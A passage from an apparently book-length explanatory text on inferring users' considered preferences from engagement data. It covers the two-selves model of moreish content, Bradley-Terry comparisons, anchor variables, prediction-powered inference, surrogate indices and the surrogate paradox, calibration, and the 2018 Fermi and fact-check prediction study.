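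Early exits are ambiguous even when the length of the video is known. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that short-video platforms frequently count skips and early exits as signs of disengagement. They often are, but a student who wants to know how to invert a matrix may leave a good video after forty seconds because it has answered her question. Her next action offers a clue. If she immediately opens another video on the same topic, the first one probably didn't answer her question. If she closes the site, it may have, though she might also have given up.

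Staying can be equally misleading. Zou and colleagues describe two states between interest and lack of interest. *Hesitation* is uncertainty and extra mental effort before a person decides whether something interests her. *Tolerance* is carrying on with something she started out of curiosity, even after realising she doesn't want it. They ran two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, using concrete situations such as clicking on a product without buying it. Nearly everyone reported hesitation, and many people described tolerance as a waste of time. On shopping and video platforms, people with more of this behaviour were also less active.

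Zou and colleagues then changed how a video platform with millions of users labelled such views for training, so that tolerating a video no longer counted as interest. The share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. That gain is worth having at such a scale, but returning is also just a behavioural signal. The researchers note that people may come back out of habit or for lack of an alternative, so the experiment doesn't establish that users were more satisfied on reflection.

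### The two-selves model

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why people might keep watching things they tolerate but don't want, without assuming that companies are greedy. They compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. He refills it to make her happy, but she was hoping he would take it away. In their model, the platform also aims only to please its users, but it can observe only what they do.

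Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The paper labels them "system 1" and "system 2" and treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants. The user watches a series of items, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- W is the outside option, the value of whatever else she could be doing during the time an item takes.
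- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Their word for this is *moreishness*.

A visit has two phases. Until the reflective self has had enough, she gains v − W on average from each item, and this phase lasts for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. It doesn't matter which self is in control during this phase, because both want to continue. Afterwards the items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when one fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes an average of p/(1 − p) further items, and each costs her W. Adding the phases together gives her expected utility and her expected engagement, measured as the number of items watched:

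g_S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

g_T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

She knows roughly what a visit is worth to her, so if g_S is negative she stays away, and both her utility and her engagement are zero.

Suppose that W = 1, q = 0.8 and v = 3. The reflective self wants five items on average and gains 2 from each, for a total of 10. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are as follows:

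| p | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Between p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, engagement nearly triples while utility falls by nine tenths. Engagement peaks at p = 10/11 (about 0.909), where the visit is worthless to her. If p rises any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey", and it would puzzle the platform's operators, who had seen only rising engagement until then.

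The platform can't recognise the danger from session length alone. Suppose it had left p at 0.1 and raised q to 0.928 by finding content that people want more of. Engagement, measured as average session length, would again be 14, but utility would be about 27.7 instead of 1.

Moreishness isn't always bad, either, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection. If v in the example rises with p, so that v = 3 + p, utility increases from 10 to about 11.5 as p goes from zero to 0.55, and then falls. In that case, a platform that eliminated all moreishness would make its users worse off. But maximising engagement would still raise p until utility is zero.

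People can also spend longer on content that gives them less utility without acting impulsively. They may stay because the content takes longer to give them what they came for, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos and a short one would have been enough. In the model, such content has a higher q but a lower v. With p = 0 and W = 1, a student who takes a concise course with q = 0.5 and v = 6 watches two videos and gets a utility of 10. If she takes a padded course with q = 0.9 and v = 1.5, she watches ten videos and gets a utility of 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or combine a longer span with a lower value. If it isn't more moreish, only a longer span can make its sessions longer, and a longer span can accompany lower utility only if each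 item is worth less.

It follows that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly the same value per item. More exactly, suppose that p never exceeds α and that v always lies within β of some value v₀. Then a platform that maximises engagement loses at most

2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

of the utility it could have provided, where T is the expected engagement with the best content for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, when the best content would give a utility of about 10. A site that carries only carefully edited lectures of similar quality might meet these conditions. A general video feed, which mixes lectures with celebrity gossip, probably doesn't.

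Kleinberg and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they don't fit it to data from any platform. It treats items as independent of one another and leaves out how habits form. The reflective self also has no time in the model to check sources, so v can be high for a lecture full of errors.

For the impulsive part of the problem, the paper suggests several ways a platform can find out what kind of content it has. The platform can ask people how many items they had wanted to watch. In the example with p = 0.9, they would say five on average when they had watched fourteen. The difference of nine equals p/(1 − p), so the platform could work out p. Minimising that difference would be a poor goal, because it is also zero for people who never visit. The platform can also survey people after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably both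 valuable and moreish.

Platforms can gather some evidence without a survey. As content becomes more moreish, users with better things to do will stop coming, while the rest stay longer. A platform that tracks only average session length will see this as an improvement, so it must also count visitors to notice the loss. It can also interrupt the feed with a suggestion to take a break. People who still want to watch will continue, but if many leave as soon as the suggestion appears, impulse was probably keeping them there.

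## Combining a few slow labels with many cheap signals

Suppose the lecture site has clicks, watch times and first impressions for a million lectures, and historians' verdicts on two hundred of them. Its operators may want to score individual lectures, estimate how good the lectures are on average, or find out whether a new ranking has improved what students see. These tasks require different mathematics, and a cheap signal that is very useful for estimating an average can be a poor guide to any particular lecture.

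### Fitting scores to comparisons

A historian may struggle to decide whether a lecture deserves six or seven out of ten, but find it easy to say which of two lectures is better. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952, whose formula also gives the choice probabilities in the drift-diffusion model, turns such comparisons into scores. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the model assumes that each item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If we write each strength as e^r, this becomes

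P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)).

For example, suppose historians prefer lecture A to lecture B in eight comparisons out of ten, and B to C in seven out of ten. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3. In this model odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A beating C are 28 to 3, or about 90%, even if nobody has compared them. The prediction can be wrong. If the historians judged accuracy when they compared A with B and style when they compared B with C, a single number per lecture can't represent their opinions.

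With more comparisons, the builder looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores. Adding five to every score therefore changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 3 by itself doesn't show whether a lecture is good.

The builder makes each lecture's score a function of things she knows about every lecture, including its cheap signals, so that she can also score the 999,800 that no historian has seen. She fits the function's weights to the historians' comparisons. Suppose that the fitted weights are 2 for the average first impression, on a scale from 0 to 1, and −1 for a sensational title. A sensational lecture with a first impression of 0.8 scores 0.6, while a plainly titled one with 0.5 scores 1.0. The model then gives a 60% chance that a historian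 would prefer the plain lecture, although viewers liked the other one better at first sight. Two hundred verdicts are enough to estimate a few such weights, but to estimate hundreds, the builder would have to add a penalty that keeps most of them small.

Students' quick comparisons can also serve as noisy labels. One way to include them is to assume that students respond to the same scores as historians, only less reliably:

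P(student prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_i − r_j)),

with β between 0 and 1. The builder estimates β from pairs that both groups have judged. When two lectures are nearly equal, the information in a comparison is proportional to β², so with β = 0.5 it takes four quick comparisons to match one slow one. That is a bargain if the quick ones take fifteen seconds each.

But the formula treats students' errors as random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that people make preference judgments under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The builder can add a confidence term to the students' formula and leave it out of the historians'. She needs slow labels to estimate that term, because confident lecturers may also be better lecturers.

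*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that correcting a cheap signal without slow labels can make results worse. Its cheap signal is a language model that compares answers, and such models often prefer long ones. Correcting for length helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. But on a collection of machine-written summaries, length correlated at 0.79 with human scores, and the same correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 0.52 to 0.43. This result comes from only 20 articles, but the problem is general, because the judge's preferences alone don't reveal whether favoring length is a bias.

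### Inferring value with an anchor

Some platforms have almost no slow labels. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) propose treating value as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that helps cause the clicks, replies and other behaviours that the platform logs. They write V = 1 if the user values an item and V = 0 if she doesn't. The platform would rank items by P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that she values the item given everything she did with it.

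Engagement data alone cannot determine this probability. If 200 out of 1,000 people click on a notification, the click log is the same whether 150 of those 200 valued it or only 50 did. Recording more kinds of behaviour doesn't solve the problem. If clicks, replies and long visits tend to occur together, we could fit a statistical model with a hidden cause behind them, but that cause could be anger or an idle afternoon. The model would also fit equally well with the labels "valued" and "not valued" swapped.

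Milli and colleagues fix the meaning of V with an *anchor variable*, a behaviour A for which the designer will state P(V = 1 | A = 1) in advance. On Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never press it on a tweet they value. They rejected the favourite button because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

The anchor must satisfy three conditions. First, a user's chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she values the item, whatever else she has done. Second, pressing it must not influence her other behaviours, which is plausible if it is usually the last thing she does. Third, once she has pressed it, what led up to the press, such as whether she clicked first, must give no further information about whether she valued the item.

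Twitter had sent some notifications at random and others that an algorithm chose. Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose, for illustration, that users clicked on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the chosen ones. Then they clicked on 10% of the notifications they didn't value, and they must have clicked on 30% of those they did value to bring the average for chosen notifications to 20%. Out of 1,000 chosen notifications, they clicked on 150 that they valued and 50 that they didn't.

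Now suppose that people press "See less often" on 10 of these 200 notifications. All 10 must be among the 50 unvalued ones, so people press the button on a fifth of the unvalued notifications they click. Suppose also that 40 of the 200 clicks led to a reply, and that one of those 40 notifications also got a "See less often". If people press the button on a fifth of unvalued notifications here too, about five of the 40 were unvalued and the other 35 had value. A clicked notification therefore has a 75% chance of having value, and one that also got a reply has an 87.5% chance.

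The figures assume that users valued half of the chosen notifications. If they valued only 30%, the same counts give 65% for a click and 82.5% for a reply, though the order is unchanged. The last step also assumes that replying doesn't itself affect whether people press "See less often". If angry people reply instead of pressing it, the method will count their replies as evidence of value.

Milli and colleagues fitted the full version to three days of notification data from millions of Twitter users. Their first model treated all behaviours as independent once V was known, and it produced mostly impossible negative probabilities, which they set to zero. The second included the steps that the app requires, such as opening a tweet before replying to it, but most behaviours then counted as evidence against value. They found that users were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking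 or opening a notification, probably because they had to see the tweet before they could judge it. Adding that link changed the results considerably:

| Behaviour | Chance of value without the link | With the link |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Stay over 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
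| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The final model also captured combinations of signals that a weighted sum would miss. A long stretch of activity in the app indicated value much more strongly when the user had entered through the notification (0.906) than when she was already in the app (0.641).

The order in the right-hand column looks sensible, but Milli and colleagues chose the model partly for that reason, and they didn't compare its output with surveys. The 1.0 for quoting is hard to believe, since people also quote tweets to mock them. The anchor is also a fast judgment, so it misses errors that viewers don't notice, just as a star rating tapped in the middle of a video does. A site that wants V to represent a considered judgment needs an anchor that comes from one, such as a failed fact-check.

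### Correcting an average

Suppose the site wants the average verdict that historians would give to all of its lectures. The 200 verdicts it has give an unbiased but imprecise estimate. Averaging a model's predictions over thousands of lectures gives a more precise estimate, but it may be badly wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. The site averages the model's predictions, measures their average error on the 200 checked lectures, and subtracts that error.

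For example, a model predicts an average of 3.9 stars for 20,000 lectures that the site picked at random. Historians rate a random 200 of these. On those 200, the model's predictions average 4.0 stars and the historians' ratings average 3.4, so the model overestimates by 0.6 on average. The corrected estimate is 3.9 − 0.6 = 3.3 stars. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that survey statisticians have long used this estimator under another name. They extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals that are valid however poor the model is.

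A poor model makes the estimate less precise, though. If the predictions vary as much as the verdicts and have a correlation of only 0.3 with them, subtracting the errors adds more noise than it removes, and the 200 labels give only as much precision as about 140 would without the model. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight λ, which the site estimates from the data. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method.

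Let the verdicts have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r with the predictions. With the best λ, the variance of the estimated average is

(1 − r²)/200 + r²/20,000.

The first term comes from the part of the verdicts that the model cannot predict, which the site observes only 200 times. The second comes from the predictable part, which it observes 20,000 times. The average of n labels alone has a variance of 1/n, so dividing 1 by this expression tells us how many labels would have been equally precise:

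| Correlation r | 200 labels do the work of | Typical error for one lecture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 266 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 388 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 1,010 | 0.44 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning studies. When predictions are plentiful, they reduce the number of slow labels needed by a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between the predictions and the slow labels. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number by only 9%, while 0.7 reduces it by about half.

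The right-hand column of the table concerns a different question. If verdicts have a standard deviation of one star and r is 0.7, the site can estimate the average verdict to within about 0.1 stars, with 95% confidence. For a single lecture with a predicted rating of 3.5, the 95% range is about 2.1 to 4.9 stars. Predictions for another million lectures would not change the error variance for that lecture, which is 1 − r² = 0.51.

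Adding viewers of the same lecture raises r until only their shared errors remain. After that, the site needs another kind of signal, such as an automatic check of the lecture's quotations or a historian's review.

A weak predictor can also make the estimate less accurate than labels alone would. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that the intervals of Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic improve on labels alone only when labels are numerous, not always, as the three had claimed. People most want the method when labels are scarce, but the site then has to estimate λ from the same few labels, and a bad estimate adds noise. For normally distributed data, Mani and colleagues prove that the method beats labels alone only if r exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is a negligible 0.07 with 200 labels, but 0.24 with 20. With 20 labels, it rises to 0.35 if the site estimates λ on one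 half of the labels and the average on the other, then swaps the halves. Mani and colleagues still see a reason to split the labels, because using all of them for both purposes biases the estimate and can make its confidence interval too narrow.

A related mistake is to train the model on the 200 verdicts and then measure its errors on the same lectures, because the errors will look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) adapts the method for sites that must use the same labels for training and correction. This version gave more precise results than setting some labels aside for training.

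When the site compares two recommenders, the relevant r is the correlation between differences in the score and differences in the historians' verdicts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows this for translation systems. A quality score might have a correlation of 0.7 with historians' verdicts across the whole site because it gives terrible lectures low marks. If both recommenders already avoid those lectures, the score may be almost useless for choosing between them. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same size, because the reduction in slow labels depends on r² and λ can be negative. If the language model being evaluated is at least as accurate as the model judging it, corrections of this sort can reduce the number of slow labels by half at most, according to earlier work cited in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges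 via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026).

All of this assumes that the checked lectures are a random sample. If historians check only famous lectures, or only some viewers answer a survey, the measured error may not apply to the rest.

### Estimating the effect of a change

The site may also want to know whether a new ranking leads students to lectures that they still endorse after their exams, but a fair experiment would take months. Economists have a similar problem with job training, whose effects on earnings can take a decade to appear. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) propose combining several early outcomes into a prediction of the late one, then estimating the intervention's effect on that prediction.

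Using data from past students, the site would fit a model that predicts a student's later judgment from early signals, such as finishing the lecture or passing a quiz. It would then randomly assign new students to the old or the new ranking, wait a week, and apply the model to both groups. The difference between the groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the method requires. The first, *unconfoundedness*, is that nothing unmeasured affects both which ranking a student gets and her outcomes. Random assignment ensures this. The second, *comparability*, is that a given set of early signals predicts the same later judgment for past students as for those in the experiment. The third and strongest, *surrogacy*, is that if we know a student's early signals and background, also knowing which ranking she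 had doesn't help us predict her later judgment.

Surrogacy can hold well enough in practice. In a Californian job-training experiment, Athey and colleagues found that they could have estimated the nine-year effect on employment from the first six quarters, with standard errors 35% smaller. The standard errors shrink because the prediction leaves out much of the later variation unrelated to the training. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), after the first month, estimates from a surrogate index became indistinguishable from estimates based on the revenue customers had actually brought in after 18 months. Policies that aimed directly at revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo, so it mattered that the index used early data to predict long-term revenue. Both studies predicted employment or money, which people can record exactly, rather than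 considered judgments.

Companies often use simpler methods. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), the most basic is an "autosurrogate", where a team takes the short-term effect on a metric, perhaps multiplies it by a conversion factor, and treats the result as the long-term effect on that metric.

The worst failure is the *surrogate paradox*, in which an intervention raises a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and yet makes the outcome worse. Suppose that the new ranking favours lectures that end each segment on a cliffhanger:

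| | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Students who finish the lecture | 40% | 60% |
| Finishers who endorse it after the exam | 70% | 50% |
| Non-finishers who endorse it | 30% | 20% |
| All students who endorse it | 46% | 38% |

The surrogate index uses only the old relationship, in which finishers endorse the lecture 70% of the time and non-finishers 30%. For the new ranking it predicts 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%, an improvement of eight points, but endorsement actually falls by eight points. Finishing still correlates with endorsement under the new ranking, so a team that checked only the correlation would miss the problem. Surrogacy fails because the cliffhangers keep people watching lectures that are worse in other ways.

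The paradox can arise even if the surrogate causes better outcomes on average and the intervention works only through the surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes this point in general terms. Suppose that every student would score 60 in the exam without the lecture. Finishing it adds 10 points for four students in five. The fifth is short of time, so finishing the lecture makes her neglect other topics and lowers her score by 20 points. On average, finishing raises scores by 4 points.

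Under the old ranking, half of the first group finish and nobody in the second does, so the average score is 64. The site then turns on autoplay, which affects only the students who are short of time, and all of them now finish. Completion rises from 40% to 60%. Past finishers scored ten points more than non-finishers, so the index predicts an average of 66, but the actual average is 60. Autoplay has raised completion among the very people it harms, much as moreish content does in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues.

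Unmeasured causes can have a similar effect. Keen students may both finish lectures and do well in exams. Part of the relationship in the old data would then come from keenness, and a ranking that gets people to finish more lectures won't make them keener. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and that engagement can rise while retention falls when it is present.

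*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Higher values of the surrogate must go with better outcomes, the intervention must not lower the surrogate anywhere in its distribution, and at each level of the surrogate, people who received the intervention must do at least as well as people who did not. Both lecture examples break the last condition, and the site can test it only by collecting slow labels under the new ranking. About 90 finishers from each ranking would be enough for a standard test to detect the drop from 70% to 50% four times out of five.

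### Calibration and abstention

If a site acts on individual predictions, its builder needs to know how far to trust them. To test the model's calibration, the builder groups held-out lectures by their predicted chance of passing a fact-check and counts how many in each group passed. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the lectures given a 70% chance will have passed.

Suppose that a Bradley–Terry model gives the favourite a 90% chance in each of a hundred pairs of lectures, but historians choose the favourite in only 75. If other groups of pairs show the same overconfidence, dividing all of the model's score differences by a constant can correct it. Here the constant is 2, which turns odds of 9 to 1 (90%) into 3 to 1 (75%). The order of the lectures stays the same, and so does the model's accuracy at picking winners.

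*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a model used as an objective only has to put items in the right order, in which case calibration wouldn't matter. That seems right for someone choosing the best of ten lectures. But an agent that has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a small inconvenience, as Arthur did at the bridge, must also know how much better one option is than another and how likely each outcome is.

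A few slow labels allow only a rough test of calibration. If the builder divides 200 labels into ten groups of 20, the observed frequency in a group whose true rate is 70% will typically be off by about ten percentage points by chance. A well-calibrated model can also be uninformative. If 70% of lectures pass the fact-check, a model that gives every lecture a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

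A calibrated model can *abstain*, or pass uncertain cases to a person. Suppose a historian's check costs $100 and a wrong verdict costs the site $400 in refunds and complaints. If the historian is never wrong, the site should order a check whenever the model has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If she is wrong 10% of the time, her errors raise the expected cost of a check to $140 and the threshold to 35%.

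Abstention guarantees usually apply only to the cases the model decides. The guarantee in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* takes the form P(model agrees with human | model evaluates) ≥ 1 − α. A model that decided only five easy cases in every hundred could meet it with α close to zero, so a builder should also report how many cases the model leaves undecided.

Abstaining can discard a great deal of information. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) studied language models that compare answers and give too much weight to citations. With stricter instructions, fewer worse answers won because of their citations, but some models began declaring ties between answers that differed in quality. Under the strictest instructions, the rate at which Claude picked a better answer that lacked citations fell by 89 percentage points, and the rate for GPT-5.5 fell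 by 98. The size of the loss also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller open model, kept more of its ability to pick the better answer than the commercial models that abstained most.

The lectures that a model refers to the historians are unusually difficult. If the site adds the historians' verdicts on them to its slow labels and then estimates the average quality of its catalogue, the estimate will be wrong. The site can avoid this by also having the historians check some lectures the model is confident about, recording the fraction of each group they check, and weighting the verdicts to match. If they check half of the uncertain lectures and a twentieth of the confident ones, each checked lecture should count as two in the first group and as twenty in the second.

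### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose that the site collects fast judgments on M lectures and slow labels on n of them, and wants the most precise estimate of the average verdict. The variance is (1 − r²)/n + r²/M. If a slow label costs c_s and a fast one costs c_f, the best split of any budget is

M/n = (r / √(1 − r²)) × √(c_s / c_f).

If a slow label costs $100, a fast judgment costs 10 cents and r = 0.7, the site should collect 31 fast judgments for every slow label. A budget of $20,000 then buys about 194 slow labels and 6,000 fast judgments, which together give an estimate as precise as 369 slow labels would. The same money spent only on slow labels would buy 200. The best ratio depends on the square root of the relative price, so if fast judgments became a hundred times cheaper, the site should buy only ten times as many for each slow label.

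Fast judgments aren't worth paying for at every price. The formulas imply that they improve on slow labels alone only if

c_f / c_s < ((1 − √(1 − r²)) / r)².

A fast judgment must cost less than a sixth as much as a slow one at r = 0.7, and less than about 1/42 as much at r = 0.3. Clicks that the site already logs are easily cheap enough. A paid rater who spends twenty minutes on each lecture might not be, if her ratings correlate only weakly with the historians' verdicts.

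The site needs to estimate r before it can use any of this, and a pilot study gives only a rough estimate. If 20 lectures show a correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.87. Fast judgments would save 14% of the slow labels at the lower end and 76% at the upper end. It is safer to start with more slow labels than the formula gives and buy fast judgments later, once the estimate of r is stable. Chen and colleagues consider a simpler situation, familiar to many teams, where the number of predictions is already fixed and the team chooses only how many slow labels to buy.

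The same budget also has to cover any repeated verdicts on the same lecture. For estimating an average, a verdict on a new lecture is always more useful than a second verdict on an old one, because it reduces both the error from the historian's slips and the error from having seen only some of the lectures. But the site needs some repeats to measure how often historians disagree with themselves. Without that, it cannot know how accurate a predictor could be.

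A team that wants to predict individual verdicts has no such simple formula, because the value of another fast judgment depends on what the model has already learned. Evans and colleagues built their dataset partly to investigate this. A team can get some idea from its own data by removing half of the slow labels from training, refitting the model, and measuring how much its held-out error rises, then doing the same with half of the fast judgments. If removing fast judgments barely changes the error, collecting more of them probably won't help. The comparison requires a random set of slow labels that the team never trains on, and collecting that set uses part of the same budget.

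## The 2018 experiment on predicting slow judgments, and later predictors

By 2018, researchers had many datasets of careful verdicts, including film reviews, court decisions and referees' scores for academic papers. Evans and colleagues couldn't use them to test whether quick answers help predict slow ones, because none recorded the person's first judgment or how long they spent reaching the final one. A referee might have spent ten minutes on a paper or two hours. The group therefore collected its own dataset, but it turned out to be a poor test of the idea.

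### Two tasks against the clock

The first task used Fermi questions, which call for rough estimates. Participants judged, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether London and Amsterdam are less than 371 miles apart by road, without looking anything up. In the second task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and could search the web. In both tasks, they gave a probability that the statement was true and tried to minimize its squared error.

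Each person answered every question three times. On a Fermi question, they had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 to revise it, and another 180 to reach a final one. The periods for political claims were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The final answer therefore came within four and a quarter minutes on a Fermi question and eight minutes on a political claim. People could also finish early, and some "slow" answers took less than 30 seconds, so these labels are slow only in comparison with the fast ones.

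More than 800 volunteers gave 18,577 answers to 2,379 Fermi questions and 7,974 answers about 1,769 political claims. In each task, half of the participants answered five questions or fewer.

Let h(q, u, t) be the probability that person u gave for question q, where t is 0 for the fast answer, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. A model has to predict h(q, u, 2), and its score is the average of

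(h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2))²

over slow answers that it did not see in training, where ĥ is its prediction. The truth of the statement doesn't enter the formula. If Alice ends up 80% sure of a false claim, the best prediction is 80%.

Evans and colleagues hid many slow labels during training to imitate a team that can collect only a few. Under "light" masking, 10% of the question-and-person pairs kept their slow answer, and under "heavy" masking 3% did. For each answer in the test set, they also removed the same person's medium answer to that question and, in four cases out of five, the fast answer as well. The model therefore usually had to predict a person's judgment of a claim from other people's answers to that claim and that person's answers to other claims. As a result, the experiment tested fast answers mostly as noisy labels, and only occasionally as inputs.

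### What the models could predict

The table gives the squared errors, where lower is better:

| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, heavy masking | Fact-checks, all slow labels | Fact-checks, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
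| Always answer 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Hierarchical regression pools everyone's answers to a question, regardless of who gave them, and models how they change over time. SVD (singular value decomposition) is a standard technique for recommending films. It represents each person and each question with a few hidden numbers, chosen to best reproduce the known answers.

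With all the slow labels, the best method reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on fact-checks, compared with always answering 50%. On Fermi questions, the typical miss fell from 37 percentage points to 31. Under heavy masking, which removed the slow label from 97% of the pairs, SVD kept about two thirds of that improvement.

The fast answers may have helped, but the table has no row for a model trained only on the remaining slow labels, so it doesn't show how much they contributed. It also has no row for repeating a person's fast answer where one was available. Very small differences between the scores probably mean nothing, since SVD did slightly better on Fermi questions under heavy masking than under light masking (0.112 against 0.113).

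The two "clairvoyant" models had access to the correct answers. The first predicts that everybody will give the correct answer with complete confidence, and it does much worse than answering 50% every time. We can use the table to work out how confident people actually were. If someone gives the correct answer a probability of p, the clairvoyant model's squared error is (1 − p)² and the 50% rule's is (p − 0.5)². The first error exceeds the second by 0.75 − p, which averaged 0.078 for Fermi questions and 0.105 for fact-checks. In their slow judgments, people therefore gave the correct answer an average probability of about 67% for Fermi questions and just under 65% for fact-checks.

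The second clairvoyant model knows whether each statement is true and predicts the average answer people give to true or false statements accordingly. It beat every ordinary method on fact-checks, so a system that could tell true claims from false ones would have predicted people's answers better. On Fermi questions, however, hierarchical regression did better without knowing the truth. Unlike the truth alone, other people's answers also show whether a question is easy or has a tempting wrong answer.

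### The pilot

Evans's slides describe an earlier pilot with 500 questions per task and participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants answered each question four times, after up to 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds for Fermi questions and up to 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds for political claims. Their average answer was on the correct side for 59% of Fermi questions at the shortest time limit and 79% at the longest. For political claims, it rose from 56% to 65%.

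Yet the squared error on political claims tended to rise with time, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Someone who answers 50% to everything has a squared error of 0.25. If she then does some research, answers 95% for whichever side it favours, and is right 65% of the time, she is more accurate, but her squared error rises to about 0.32. The error on Fermi questions tended to fall, though only for the more accurate participants. Even the best fifth of participants stopped improving on political claims after about 200 seconds.

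A model that accurately predicted these slow answers would reproduce their misplaced confidence. The pilot's models avoided this problem because they predicted professional fact-checkers' verdicts and the computed Fermi answers. The 2018 models had to predict each participant's own final answer, including any overconfidence, though this task is closer to predicting what a particular student would think of a lecture.

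The pilot also provides some evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of human time between quick and slow answers. Evans compared two datasets that took the same total time to collect, one with about ten of the quickest answers for every slower one and the other with about two. He concluded that giving people time for research and calculation helped the models. This result is tentative because each task had only 500 questions.

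For the main study, the group switched from Mechanical Turk workers to volunteers from social media. The group had found it hard to design payments that rewarded honest effort, because workers could answer 50% every time or look up the Fermi answers.

### Why the dataset fell short

Evans and colleagues found that the fast and slow answers were too similar. The slow ones were more accurate, but by less than the group had hoped. There were signs of this in the pilot, where most participants used much less time than they had. On political claims, only 12% of answers crossed from one side of 50% to the other in the second period, 11% in the third and 5% in the fourth. If people rarely change their minds, a model has few examples from which to learn when they will. The group recommended tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, so that people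 have a reason to continue.

The second problem was that differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The group ranked participants by their accuracy on a random half of the data, compared them on the other half, and could not rule out that the best two thirds were equally good. Film recommendation relies on finding people with similar tastes, which is impossible if the apparent differences between people are due to chance. The answers also carried little information about each person. People were usually almost certain on easy questions and close to 50% on hard ones, and they rarely went below 60% on true statements. A written review or a rating on several scales would reveal more, but would be harder to predict.

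Finally, the models couldn't use the questions' wording. Each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, so the language models of the time overfitted, learning quirks of the training questions that didn't carry over to new ones. This matters most for questions that nobody has answered yet, because the text is the only information a model has about them.

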